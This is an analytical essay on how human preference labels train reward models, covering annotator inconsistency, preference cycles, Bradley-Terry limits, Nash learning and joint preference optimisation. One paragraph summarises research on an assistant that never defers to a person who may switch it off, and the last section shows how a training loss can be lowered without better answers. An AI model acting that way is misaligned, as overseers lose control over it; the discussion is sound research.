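*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) asks the more basic question of whether an annotator's answer reflects a preference at all. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers, because they had no opinion and were being cooperative. The paper applies this finding to AI training data. It divides annotations into four types and illustrates them with people who gave very different scores to exactly the same exchange with a chatbot.

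| Type | Source of the answer | Example (scores out of 100) | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the form requires it | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
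| Measurement artefact | The task went wrong, for instance through careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may still be loosely formed | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political judgement | Use for training, allowing for differences between people |

Wang's deliberating traveller has a constructed preference, which the paper treats as partial evidence. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible. But someone with a non-attitude has no underlying preference for their varying choices to reveal.

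The proposed tests all check for consistency. Showing an annotator the same item on another day can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it without changing its meaning can expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the options identifies people who choose by position. A fourth test checks whether someone's choices are consistent across several items that involve the same value. None of these tests detects differences in how annotators interpret the criterion. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every test. Their disagreement about the two replies to the frightened patient would look like a difference in preferences, even though they were answering different questions.

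The researchers ran the first two tests on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The exchanges were exactly the same in 44 of the inconsistent cases, and the researchers classified 25 of those as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine. The non-attitudes are therefore 57% of a set already known to be inconsistent, not 57% of all annotations. The classification also depends partly on content. A routine greeting gives no basis for a preference, so inconsistent scores for one count as non-attitudes almost by definition.

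People can rate the same request differently when it is reworded. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

Both datasets contain scores for single items, so they provide only indirect evidence about choices between two responses. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for someone with a stable opinion that neither response is better. That person, if forced to choose repeatedly between the complete reply and the gentle one, might alternate, fail the test of consistency over time and be classified as having no attitude. A form with an "incomparable" option would at least let the annotator record that opinion.

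### What people do when options share few attributes

Psychologists have long studied this kind of choice. Two televisions are easy to compare on screen size and picture quality, but a refrigerator has neither. Johnson (1984), in *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, proposed that people compare such products by moving to more abstract attributes until they reach one that both have. Johnson calls products "noncomparable" when they are described by different attributes, a much weaker condition than the one Chang illustrates with fried eggs and the number four.

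In his first experiment, eleven students thought aloud about 22 choices facing other people, such as Susan, who has enough birthday money for a bicycle or a stereo. Each choice was between two products of the same type, two related products such as a stereo and a television, or two very different products such as a washer and a stereo. Independent raters scored the abstractness of every attribute the students mentioned, from 0 to 10. The average score for attributes used in comparisons rose from 4.33 for products of the same type to 5.95 for related products and 7.11 for very different ones. Students most often compared the very different products on "necessity". The students' knowledge of the products made no difference.

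The sample was very small, and Johnson acknowledges that people explaining someone else's choice may describe strategies that are easy to justify. In a second experiment, people chose for themselves between described products, and comparability again strongly affected how abstract the comparisons were.

Any chatbot responses can be compared on "helpfulness", just as a washer and a stereo can be compared on "necessity", but each annotator has to work out what helpfulness means in the case at hand. There is more to work out when the responses have less in common. Johnson (1989) later found that choosing among unlike products is a more constructive, bottom-up process than choosing among similar ones. According to Bettman and Sujan, though, the difficulty may come less from the products than from the lack of a ready criterion. When they made one available, people responded to unlike products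 much as they did to similar ones. This supports giving annotators a definite criterion, although whoever writes it then makes part of the judgement.

People also simplify their choices. In *Similarity and Alignment in Choice*, Markman and Medin (1995) found that people choosing between options give more weight to differences in attributes the options share than to features only one option has. For example, two colleges with classes of 12 and 30 students differ in a shared attribute, class size, but a famous observatory at only one of them has no counterpart at the other. Psychologists have since disputed whether differences in shared attributes always stand out more, and people asked how dissimilar two things are may focus on what is unique to each.

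If the effect carries over to annotation, it would give length, layout and tone more weight than virtues that only one response has, because every response has a length, a layout and a tone. That would fit the prominence of verbosity and format in *Diverging Preferences*, though it doesn't mean that longer responses always win. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses had the same average length, 49.5 words. People can disagree about length in individual pairs without favouring long responses overall.

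Seeing two options together can also reverse a judgement. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many, but they can recognise a torn cover as a defect without comparing.

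Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they asked workers to rate two responses side by side on the same 1 to 7 scale. The resulting order conflicted with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. This matters because chatbot users normally see only one response. An annotator who sees the gentle reply beside the complete one can easily notice that it leaves out the survival figures, but a frightened patient who receives only the gentle reply has nothing to compare it with.

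### Does the noise average out?

Combining many noisy labels gives a more reliable result when one response really is better than the other. If each annotator independently picks the better response 73% of the time, the majority of three annotators will be right 82% of the time, and the majority of nine 93%. A reward model gets a similar benefit from pooling thousands of pairs, which helps to explain how the inconsistent labels collected by Bansal and colleagues could still produce a much better model.

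Suppose neither response is better and every annotator picks arbitrarily. Three annotators who must choose will still produce a majority, and a second group of three would reverse it half the time. A very large group would split almost evenly. That split describes the annotators accurately, but two equally good responses would produce it too. Collecting more labels therefore removes the sampling error but not the ambiguity in Wang's example.

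Averaging is more misleading when annotators who can't rank two responses tend to choose in the same way. Suppose neither reply to the patient is better, but 70% of annotators break the tie by choosing the longer one. The split stays near 70 to 30 however many annotators are added, and the Bradley-Terry model treats it as a reward gap of 0.85. More data makes that number more precise, but it still doesn't measure which reply helps more. Differences of opinion can produce an equally stable split. If 60% of a pool of annotators like brief answers, the average describes that pool and will change when the developer recruits elsewhere.

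There is some evidence that real annotators' inconsistency is systematic. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as random. Part of the pattern may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model, and they accept that more complex statistical models, with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for some of these patterns.

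Such models need the same person to judge the same item more than once, which seldom happens in most preference datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would cost little. Repeats would help to separate settled preferences from arbitrary picks, provided annotators didn't just remember their earlier answers. They would be less useful for identifying the traveller who talked himself into Lisbon, because he really does prefer it by the time he is asked again.

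## What a single reward score assumes about unlike responses

A reward model trained on preference labels gives each response a single number, so its ranking of responses is always complete and transitive. It is complete because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because if r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C). The ranking has both properties even when the judgements behind the labels have neither. The same is true of DPO, since its implicit reward is also one number per response.

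The Bradley-Terry model goes further and fixes the sizes of the gaps. If annotators prefer A to B with probability p, then r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Gaps add up, so

log-odds of A over C = log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C

and any two of these comparisons determine the third. Unlike responses can break this rule in two ways. An annotator may have no complete ranking of them, or several annotators with perfectly good rankings may produce majority verdicts that go round in a circle.

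### An annotator whose priorities shift

Suppose we score replies to the frightened patient on information and gentleness. Reply A scores (2, 0), because it has all the facts and no comfort. Reply B scores (0, 2). Reply C scores (1, 0), with half of A's facts and no more warmth. An annotator gives information a weight w and gentleness a weight 1 − w, then picks the reply with the higher total. But the annotator has no settled view of how much each should count, so w takes a new value for each judgement, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The totals are

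A = 2w, B = 2 − 2w, C = w

A beats B when w is above 1/2, which happens half the time. B beats C when w is below 2/3, which happens two-thirds of the time. A always beats C, since 2w is more than w.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two facts gives A and B the same score, because they split evenly. B beats C by two to one, so B scores log 2, or about 0.69, above C. A must then also score 0.69 above C. The model therefore predicts that A beats C only two times in three, whereas the annotator never picks C over A.

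Adding the missing comparison to the data doesn't solve the problem. If the annotator judges all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are wrong about every pair, and they imply a preference for A over B that the annotator doesn't have.

| Pair | Annotator's choices | Scores fitted to the first two pairs | Scores fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 63% |
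| B over C | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| A over C | 100% | 67% | 87% |

In any model where a higher score means a better chance of winning, whether or not its curve is logistic, an even split between A and B requires equal scores, and therefore equal records against C. Tversky and Russo examined this requirement in *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices* (1969) and linked its failures to similarity. A and C differ only in how much information they give, so the choice between them is easy. B and C differ in two respects, so the choice depends on how the annotator weighs one against the other. Each reply's score represents only how good it is, so the model can't account for how similar two replies are.

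The small improvement test shows the same pattern. If we raise A's information score to 2.2, the new version always beats the old one, but it beats B only 52% of the time, up from 50%.

If "better" means better at every weight, A is better than C, and B is neither better nor worse than either of them. This ordering is transitive and has no cycles, but it is not complete.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes forced choices in a similar way. A person with two competing utilities may combine them using a hidden weight. She may reverse her choice when she sees the same pair on another day, and a system that learns from her choices will treat the reversal as a mistake.

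They distinguish this from limited discernment, where a person has a single utility but can't tell close options apart. With the usual random noise around that utility, an even split means the options are about equally good, and a large enough difference in quality always settles the choice. A person with two utilities can be evenly split between options that are far apart. For example, replies scoring (200, 0) and (0, 200) would divide our annotator exactly as A and B do. A learner that assumes noise around one utility therefore wrongly infers that such replies are about equally good.

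The mistake can affect an assistant's behaviour as well as the scores. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an AI assistant can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the assistant is certain of her utility and treats her choices as error-prone, deferring to her is never its best move. If she reverses a choice because the options are incomparable, the assistant would treat the reversal as an error, and she would lose influence over it as a result.

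### Three annotators and no majority ranking

The earlier example of the user who has lost enthusiasm for a career can also show how transitivity fails. Three annotators rank three responses: a list of five ideas, a clarifying question and a few sentences of encouragement.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List | Question | Encouragement |
| 2 | Question | Encouragement | List |
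| 3 | Encouragement | List | Question |

The list beats the question, the question beats the encouragement, and the encouragement beats the list, each by two votes to one. Each annotator's ranking is complete and transitive, yet the majority's preferences are circular. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all three pairs are equal, so the model predicts an even split where the annotators divided two to one. The error is larger if the data contain only the first two pairs. The list then scores 1.39 points above the encouragement, and the model predicts that the list wins 80% of the time, when its real rate is 33%. Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, so a developer would seldom have the third pair needed to detect the error.

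In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, leaving exact ties aside, some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if the responses contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a function because it would require r(list) > r(question) > r(encouragement) > r(list). If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others, since otherwise we could go from each response to one that beats it until we returned to one we had already visited. We can give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, assigning a lower score each time. The paper also shows that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

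The theorem requires only that the scores put responses in the right order. The improved version of A, reply B and reply C meet this condition because the majority order is A, B, C, although no Bradley-Terry scores match how often each one wins.

Training can also miss a correct order when one exists. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats both X and Y by three votes to two, but X beats Y by five to zero, so X has seven wins and Z has six. Bradley-Terry scores therefore rank X first if they are fitted to data in which each pair is compared equally often. A language model that fully maximised those scores would always produce X.

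How common cycles are depends on what we assume about annotators. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among them produce a cycle. If three annotators each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so on average six or seven of those would be cyclic. The paper proves that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also when some responses are more likely than others to rank high, as long as their advantages stay within fixed limits.

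These are probabilities under assumed distributions of opinion, and those assumptions make cycles more likely. Real annotators share many of their reasons for preferring one response to another, and few of them would put a garbled answer first. Even when a large set almost certainly contains a cycle, a single score can still order most pairs correctly. In the ten-response example, 17 triples in 18 have no cycle. The result rules out a perfect reward function, but it doesn't measure how bad the best one is.

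### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A direct remedy is to show a model both responses and train it to predict which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, but its prediction may change with the order of the responses, and comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "general preference model" that avoids both problems. It processes each response once and gives it a vector instead of a single score.

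In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, (a, b), and the score for a pair is

s(y₁ over y₂) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

The probability of preferring y₁ is σ(s), where σ is the same logistic function as before. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, a property called antisymmetry, so the two probabilities add up to one. If b equals 1 for every response, s becomes a₁ − a₂, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

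If the vectors are drawn as arrows, the score is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second, so each response beats those whose arrows are less than half a turn ahead of its own. Three arrows of length 0.89, a third of a turn apart, reproduce the career-advice cycle, with each response beating the next 67% of the time. The score can also reproduce the shifting annotator's choices. A and B split evenly if their arrows point in the same direction. If A's arrow is also 6.6 times as long as B's, and B beats C 67% of the time, then A beats C 99% of the time.

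With larger vectors, the score is a sum of several scores of this form. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores for k responses. In their experiments, they used vectors of two to eight numbers, scaled to a fixed length, and the prompt determined the weight of each score in the sum.

The general preference model correctly predicted every comparison in four sets of cyclic preferences, which were built from the UltraFeedback dataset using qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63% correctly. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a single score can get at most 67% right on a balanced test. Three of the four reward models came close to that limit, although the paper likens the reward models' results to random guessing.

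The results on ordinary preference data are harder to interpret. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best general preference model built on a 2-billion-parameter language model scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench measures how often a model picks the accepted answer over a rejected one, so a higher score may come from a more flexible output layer and doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

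Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model on these scores and had GPT-4-turbo compare its answers with GPT-4-turbo's own. The general preference model led to a higher win rate than the Bradley-Terry model in all 12 matched comparisons, but to a lower one in 10 of the 12 after a correction for length. In one typical pair of runs, the general preference model led to answers that were a fifth longer, so GPT-4-turbo's bias toward long answers may explain much of the apparent gain.

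### Training against an opponent

A developer with a pairwise model can't simply train a language model to produce the highest-scoring response, because in a cycle there isn't one. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, turns training into a game between two policies. Each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's, and the aim is to find

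the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Because the game treats both sides alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In practice, each player's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues analyse the limit as that penalty goes to zero.

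In the career-advice cycle, the equilibrium gives each of the three answers a third of the time. A policy that always gave the list would lose two times in three to one that always gave encouragement, and always giving either of the other answers could be beaten in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when no response beats every other by a majority. In their random-ranking models, the chance that there is such a winning response falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, this chance roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences where fully optimised RLHF would settle on one response.

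That protection is limited. In one of their examples, a response beats its three rivals with 51%, 52% and 53% of the vote, and the equilibrium policy produces only that response. Even when the equilibrium does mix responses, the proportions needn't match what people want, because they are set to make the policy hard to beat rather than to represent the population. Suppose 40% of annotators have the first ranking in the table above, 20% the second and 40% the third. The list beats the question 80% of the time, and each of the other two majorities is 60%. At equilibrium the policy gives the list 20% of the time, the question 20% and the encouragement 60%, although the list and the encouragement are each the first choice of 40% of annotators.

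### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most preferences probably have a large transitive part, such as the agreement that a correct answer beats a garbled one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, argue that the general preference model can struggle to combine such agreement with a cycle. When vectors of two numbers are drawn as arrows, a response that beats all three members of a cycle must have all three of their arrows within the half turn ahead of its own. But arrows within a half turn run in order from first to last, so they can't form a cycle. Longer vectors can represent both, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

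Their hybrid reward-cyclic model gives every response an ordinary reward as well as a vector, and adds the two contributions:

s(y₁ over y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + c(y₁, y₂)

Here c is a score from a general preference model. A response that beats every other response can now have a high reward, regardless of the vectors. The design draws on a theorem from game theory that any antisymmetric score splits in exactly one way into a difference of rewards and a remainder that averages to zero for each response.

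We can do the split by hand for the population of 40%, 20% and 40%. The log-odds are 1.39 for the list over the question, 0.41 for the question over the encouragement and 0.41 for the encouragement over the list. A response's reward is its average log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself, which gives 0.33 for the list, 0 for the encouragement and −0.33 for the question. Subtracting the differences in reward from the log-odds leaves a pure cycle, with 0.73 each for the list over the question, the question over the encouragement and the encouragement over the list.

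Despite its name, the cyclic part includes everything that doesn't add up along a scale, including the effect of similarity, so a large value isn't evidence that the majority's preferences form a cycle. If we split the shifting annotator's choices in the same way, taking A's win rate over C as 99%, the cyclic part is 1.30 in every pair, even though those preferences contain no cycle.

The hybrid learned faster than the general preference model, and ended up more accurate, on preferences constructed to contain both a cycle and a dominant response. Its advantage was about one point on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to find the best of four responses. With the smaller language model the hybrid scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger one it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for both of the others. Huang and colleagues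 emphasise its lead on questions with several equally good answers, but with the larger model that lead was 74.5% to 73.5%, or 76 questions to 75 out of 102. They also found that removing one of the hybrid's constraints could raise the overall score by more than half a point, so a lead of one point is weak evidence for the theory behind the hybrid.

Training a language model on the hybrid's scores produced larger differences. Huang and colleagues give the reward part double weight and the cyclic part none in the first round, then gradually move both towards equal weight. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the resulting model won 46.8% of its comparisons. With a fixed training target, a model trained on Bradley-Terry scores won 40.9%, and one trained on scores from the general preference model won 42.1%.

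The two parts separate less cleanly in practice than in the theorem. The vectors should average to zero if they are to contribute nothing to the ranking. In a trained model that Huang and colleagues checked, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and they accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the transitive signal. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how far people's preferences depart from a ranking.

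### What a probability of one half leaves open

All three methods drop transitivity but still assign a probability to every pair. For replies A and B that probability is one half, which can mean that the replies are tied, that people are divided over which is better, or that the replies are incommensurable. The methods have no separate "incomparable" outcome, so the model has no other way to represent a pair that an annotator can't rank.

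The small improvement test can rule out a tie, and a general preference model could learn the pattern the test relies on if the data included the improved reply. But if a large group of annotators each had a fixed weight, with the weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, their pooled choices would match the shifting annotator's for every pair. No pairwise model could then distinguish a divided population from an undecided person. Doing so would require repeated judgements by the same people.

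Pooled comparisons also hide how a population divides. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences among them, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would in a second group where all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet a third of the second group would put Y first, and nobody in the first group does.

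Nash learning doesn't determine which reply in such a pair to send either. For replies A, B and C, every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, so the policy could always send the frightened patient the blunt reply, always send the gentle one, or choose between them at random. With the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, the policy would favour whichever of the two that model was already more likely to write.

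## Joint preference optimisation across different instructions

The methods described so far all compare responses to the same prompt. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons between responses to different prompts, which they call instructions, and proposed joint preference optimisation (JPO) to train models on these comparisons. Hritik Bansal had also led the 2023 study that found conflicts between ratings and choices. The team posted the paper in 2024 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. They first released the code and trained models, the *dove checkpoints*, under the method's original name, DOVE.

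The idea starts from an everyday judgement, in which someone reading reviews in an online shop may prefer an accurate, detailed review of a camera to a vague review of a film. The camera and the film don't need to be comparable, because the reader is judging how well each review assesses its subject. In Chang's terms, the covering consideration is how well a response answers its own prompt, which applies to both career advice and a bear story.

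### Comparing answers to two prompts

In the paper's opening example, one prompt asks for a list of four fruits, and the response is "Apple, Orange, Banana, Grape". Another asks for beach activities, and the response is "wear sunscreen, don't litter". The annotator prefers the first response because it lists fruits as asked, while the second lists no activities.

The researchers used two existing datasets with two responses to every prompt. Each prompt in TL;DR is a Reddit post to summarise, while Anthropic-Helpful contains open-ended requests to a chatbot. For the same-prompt comparisons, annotators compared the two responses to each prompt. For the cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers paired a randomly chosen response to one prompt with a randomly chosen response to another.

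OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did most of the labelling, at a cost of about $100 for roughly 50,000 comparisons. The researchers gave it each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They also collected 2,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, who could answer "equal" if the responses seemed equally good or bad, or if they couldn't decide. That answer therefore combines several of the five reasons for pressing "no preference".

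The paper describes GPT-3.5's task as choosing which of two responses better answers its own instruction. The task is worded more loosely in the appendix, where GPT-3.5 is asked which response is "better" and told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Accuracy includes consistency with the instruction, but GPT-3.5 still had to decide how much each quality counted and whether to allow for one instruction being harder than the other.

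Cross-prompt comparisons require only one response per prompt, which helps with languages such as Kalamang, where text is scarce. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the 11,800 prompts from TL;DR, with one response each, give nearly 70 million pairs. Cross-prompt comparisons can also rank two winning responses or two losing responses against each other, whereas a same-prompt label shows only that a response beat its rival.

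### What the annotators decided

Crowdworkers agreed with one another nearly as often on cross-prompt comparisons of chatbot answers as on same-prompt ones, but less often on summaries.

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Same-prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Same-prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| TL;DR | Cross-prompt | 62% | 60% |
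| Anthropic-Helpful | Cross-prompt | 68.8% | 71% |

The paper's text gives the average human agreement on cross-prompt pairs as 68%, but the two figures in its table, 62% and 68.8%, average 65.4%. The table is probably right, since its overall average of 67.5% is consistent with those two figures and not with an average of 68%. The text's higher figure makes cross-prompt judgements look almost as reliable as same-prompt ones on both datasets.

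It is also unclear how far these rates exceed chance, because the paper doesn't explain how it scored a pair when only one annotator answered "equal". Bansal's 2023 study counted that as half a match. If this paper did the same, two people who answered at random, saying "equal" 29% of the time, would agree on about 54% of pairs.

The 29% figure comes from the paper's first main finding. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one in 71% of cross-prompt comparisons and called the other 29% ties. The percentage appears to average over both datasets and over human and GPT-3.5 labels. Bansal and colleagues conclude that same-prompt comparisons hide valid preferences. Some surely are valid. For example, one worker preferred a suggestion that an itchy dog might have dry skin to a reply that refused to discuss chili recipes, although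 both had lost their same-prompt comparisons. But annotators can also make up a preference on the spot, as research on non-attitudes shows, and the study didn't ask anyone the same question twice.

When a response that had won its same-prompt comparison was compared with one that had lost, the previous loser won in 19% of cases and tied in 28%. Bansal and colleagues were surprised by this second finding, which they take as evidence that preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

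Much of this would happen even if context made no difference. Suppose every response has a fixed quality on one shared scale, and quality varies in the same way for every prompt. If we take two responses to one prompt and two to another, the loser of the first pair beats the winner of the second only when the first pair takes the top two places among the four. There are six equally likely ways to fill those places, so this happens one time in six, or 17%. The observed rate, excluding ties, was about 26%. Annotator errors in roughly 15% of the cross-prompt comparisons would account for the difference. So would differences in difficulty between prompts, since the worse of two answers to an easy prompt may still be quite good. The finding is a reminder that a rejected response isn't necessarily bad, but it isn't much evidence of a shift in people's preferences.

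The workers' explanations are better evidence of such a shift. For a TL;DR post by someone whose fiancée never gave presents, a worker rejected a fairly full summary in favour of one that was more direct and easier to read. In the cross-prompt comparison, the full summary beat a summary of a post about an atheist attracted to a devout Christian, because it gave "a fuller picture of the author's internal feelings". The criterion had moved from ease of reading to emotional detail. In another case, a worker chose an answer about uses for garlic over its rival because the garlic answer was relevant. When the same answer was compared with one about burning paper in a fireplace, the explanation was that the garlic answer "didn't answer the query".

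### The objective and its missing minus sign

Write (x₁, y₁) for the preferred prompt and response, and (x₂, y₂) for the other pair. The JPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(x₁, y₁) / π_ref(x₁, y₁)] − β log [π(x₂, y₂) / π_ref(x₂, y₂)] )

where π(x, y) is the joint probability that the language model, starting from a blank page, would write the prompt and then the response. As in DPO, π_ref is the reference model and β controls how far training moves away from it.

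The paper omits the formula's leading minus sign but says that training minimises it. Minimising the formula as printed would teach the model to favour the rejected pair, since log σ(z) is smallest when z is large and negative. The paper's DPO formula has the same omission, so this is clearly a slip. The experiments used DPO code from TRL, an open-source training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the default loss as fitting a classifier under the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the correct sign.

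A joint probability is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the response given the prompt, so each log-ratio splits into two:

log [π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)] = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + log [π(x) / π_ref(x)]

The first part of JPO's log-ratio is the "answer term", which is DPO's log-ratio for the response. The second is the "instruction term", which measures how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to write the prompt. If the two prompts are the same, the instruction terms are equal and cancel when one log-ratio is subtracted from the other, leaving only the answer terms and making the loss identical to DPO's. JPO can therefore train on same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons together.

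### What replaces the constants

In DPO, comparing responses to different prompts leaves β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) in the formula alongside the response terms. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that methods that learn from one response at a time have no second response to cancel the prompt's term, so they have to learn it explicitly.

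In JPO, the instruction term occupies the place of log Z(x). Bansal and colleagues call it a correction factor but don't show that it is the right correction. We can check by supposing that the language model chooses its own prompts, and that the developer trains it to maximise

average reward under π(x, y) − β × KL(π(x, y) ‖ π_ref(x, y))

The argument that gave DPO's best policy now gives

π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

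Here Z is a single sum over all prompts and responses, so it cancels in every comparison, including those between different prompts. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly the JPO loss. Adding up π*(x, y) over all the responses to a prompt gives the probability of the prompt itself:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x) / Z

The instruction term at the optimum is therefore log Z(x) − log Z. This differs from the missing constant only by log Z, which is the same for every prompt. JPO's substitution is exact if the Bradley-Terry model holds across prompts and training reaches the optimum.

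Suppose prompt P has two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and prompt Q has two with rewards 3 and 2. Let β be 1, and let the reference model be equally likely to write either prompt and either response. The best joint policy writes P 12% of the time and Q 88%. In a comparison between the better response to P and the worse response to Q, the answer terms are 0.38 and −0.62, which favour P by 1. The instruction terms are −1.43 and 0.57, which favour Q by 2. Together they favour Q by 1, which matches the gap between the rewards of 1 and 2. Using only the answer terms would give a predicted win rate of 73% for the response to P, but the true rate is 27%.

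The joint policy has become more likely to generate prompt Q, which is of no use in a chatbot because a chatbot is given its prompts. In theory the change also does no harm, since the policy still produces the better response to either prompt 73% of the time, as it would with ordinary RLHF.

The instruction term could keep answers from being penalised for their prompts. Z(x) is large when the reference model tends to answer x well, and *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), which gives less weight to comparisons between dissimilar prompts, suggests that differences in Z(x) could reflect how effectively the model handles each prompt. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a small open model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher when the prompt was clear and well specified. Scores for different prompts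 aren't guaranteed to share a scale, which weakens this evidence, but it would be surprising if vague prompts drew equally good answers. A label comparing responses to different prompts may therefore partly reflect the quality of the prompts. JPO can attribute that part of the result to the instruction term, whereas a loss with only answer terms would have to attribute it to the responses.

### Lowering the loss without improving the answers

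When the two prompts differ, each update makes the preferred prompt and its response more likely, and the rejected prompt and its response less likely. The model could therefore reduce the loss by changing only the probabilities of the prompts, without learning anything about which answers are good.

The main experiments used β = 0.1. Suppose the model starts as a copy of the reference, so that both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred prompt by 5 and lowers that of the rejected prompt by 5, the gap becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31, even if the probability of each response given its prompt doesn't change.

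This would be especially easy in TL;DR, where each prompt contains a whole Reddit post and each response is a short summary. If each post is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the model would need to make each token only about 1.7% more likely in one post and 1.7% less likely in the other. To get the same reduction from two 30-token summaries, it would need to make each token about 18% more likely in one and about 15% less likely in the other.

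The cross-prompt data doesn't prevent this. The researchers picked only one response for each prompt, so a prompt always appears with the same response in cross-prompt comparisons, and the labels can't show whether a pair won because of its prompt or its response. Adding same-prompt comparisons helps the model learn about responses, but it doesn't constrain the instruction terms, because they cancel in those comparisons.

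The results suggest that the model didn't rely on the loophole alone. Training only on cross-prompt comparisons from TL;DR produced summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to the dataset's reference summaries 71.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% before preference training. Changing only the prompts' probabilities could hardly have produced that gain. But the paper doesn't report how much those probabilities moved or compare training with and without the instruction term.

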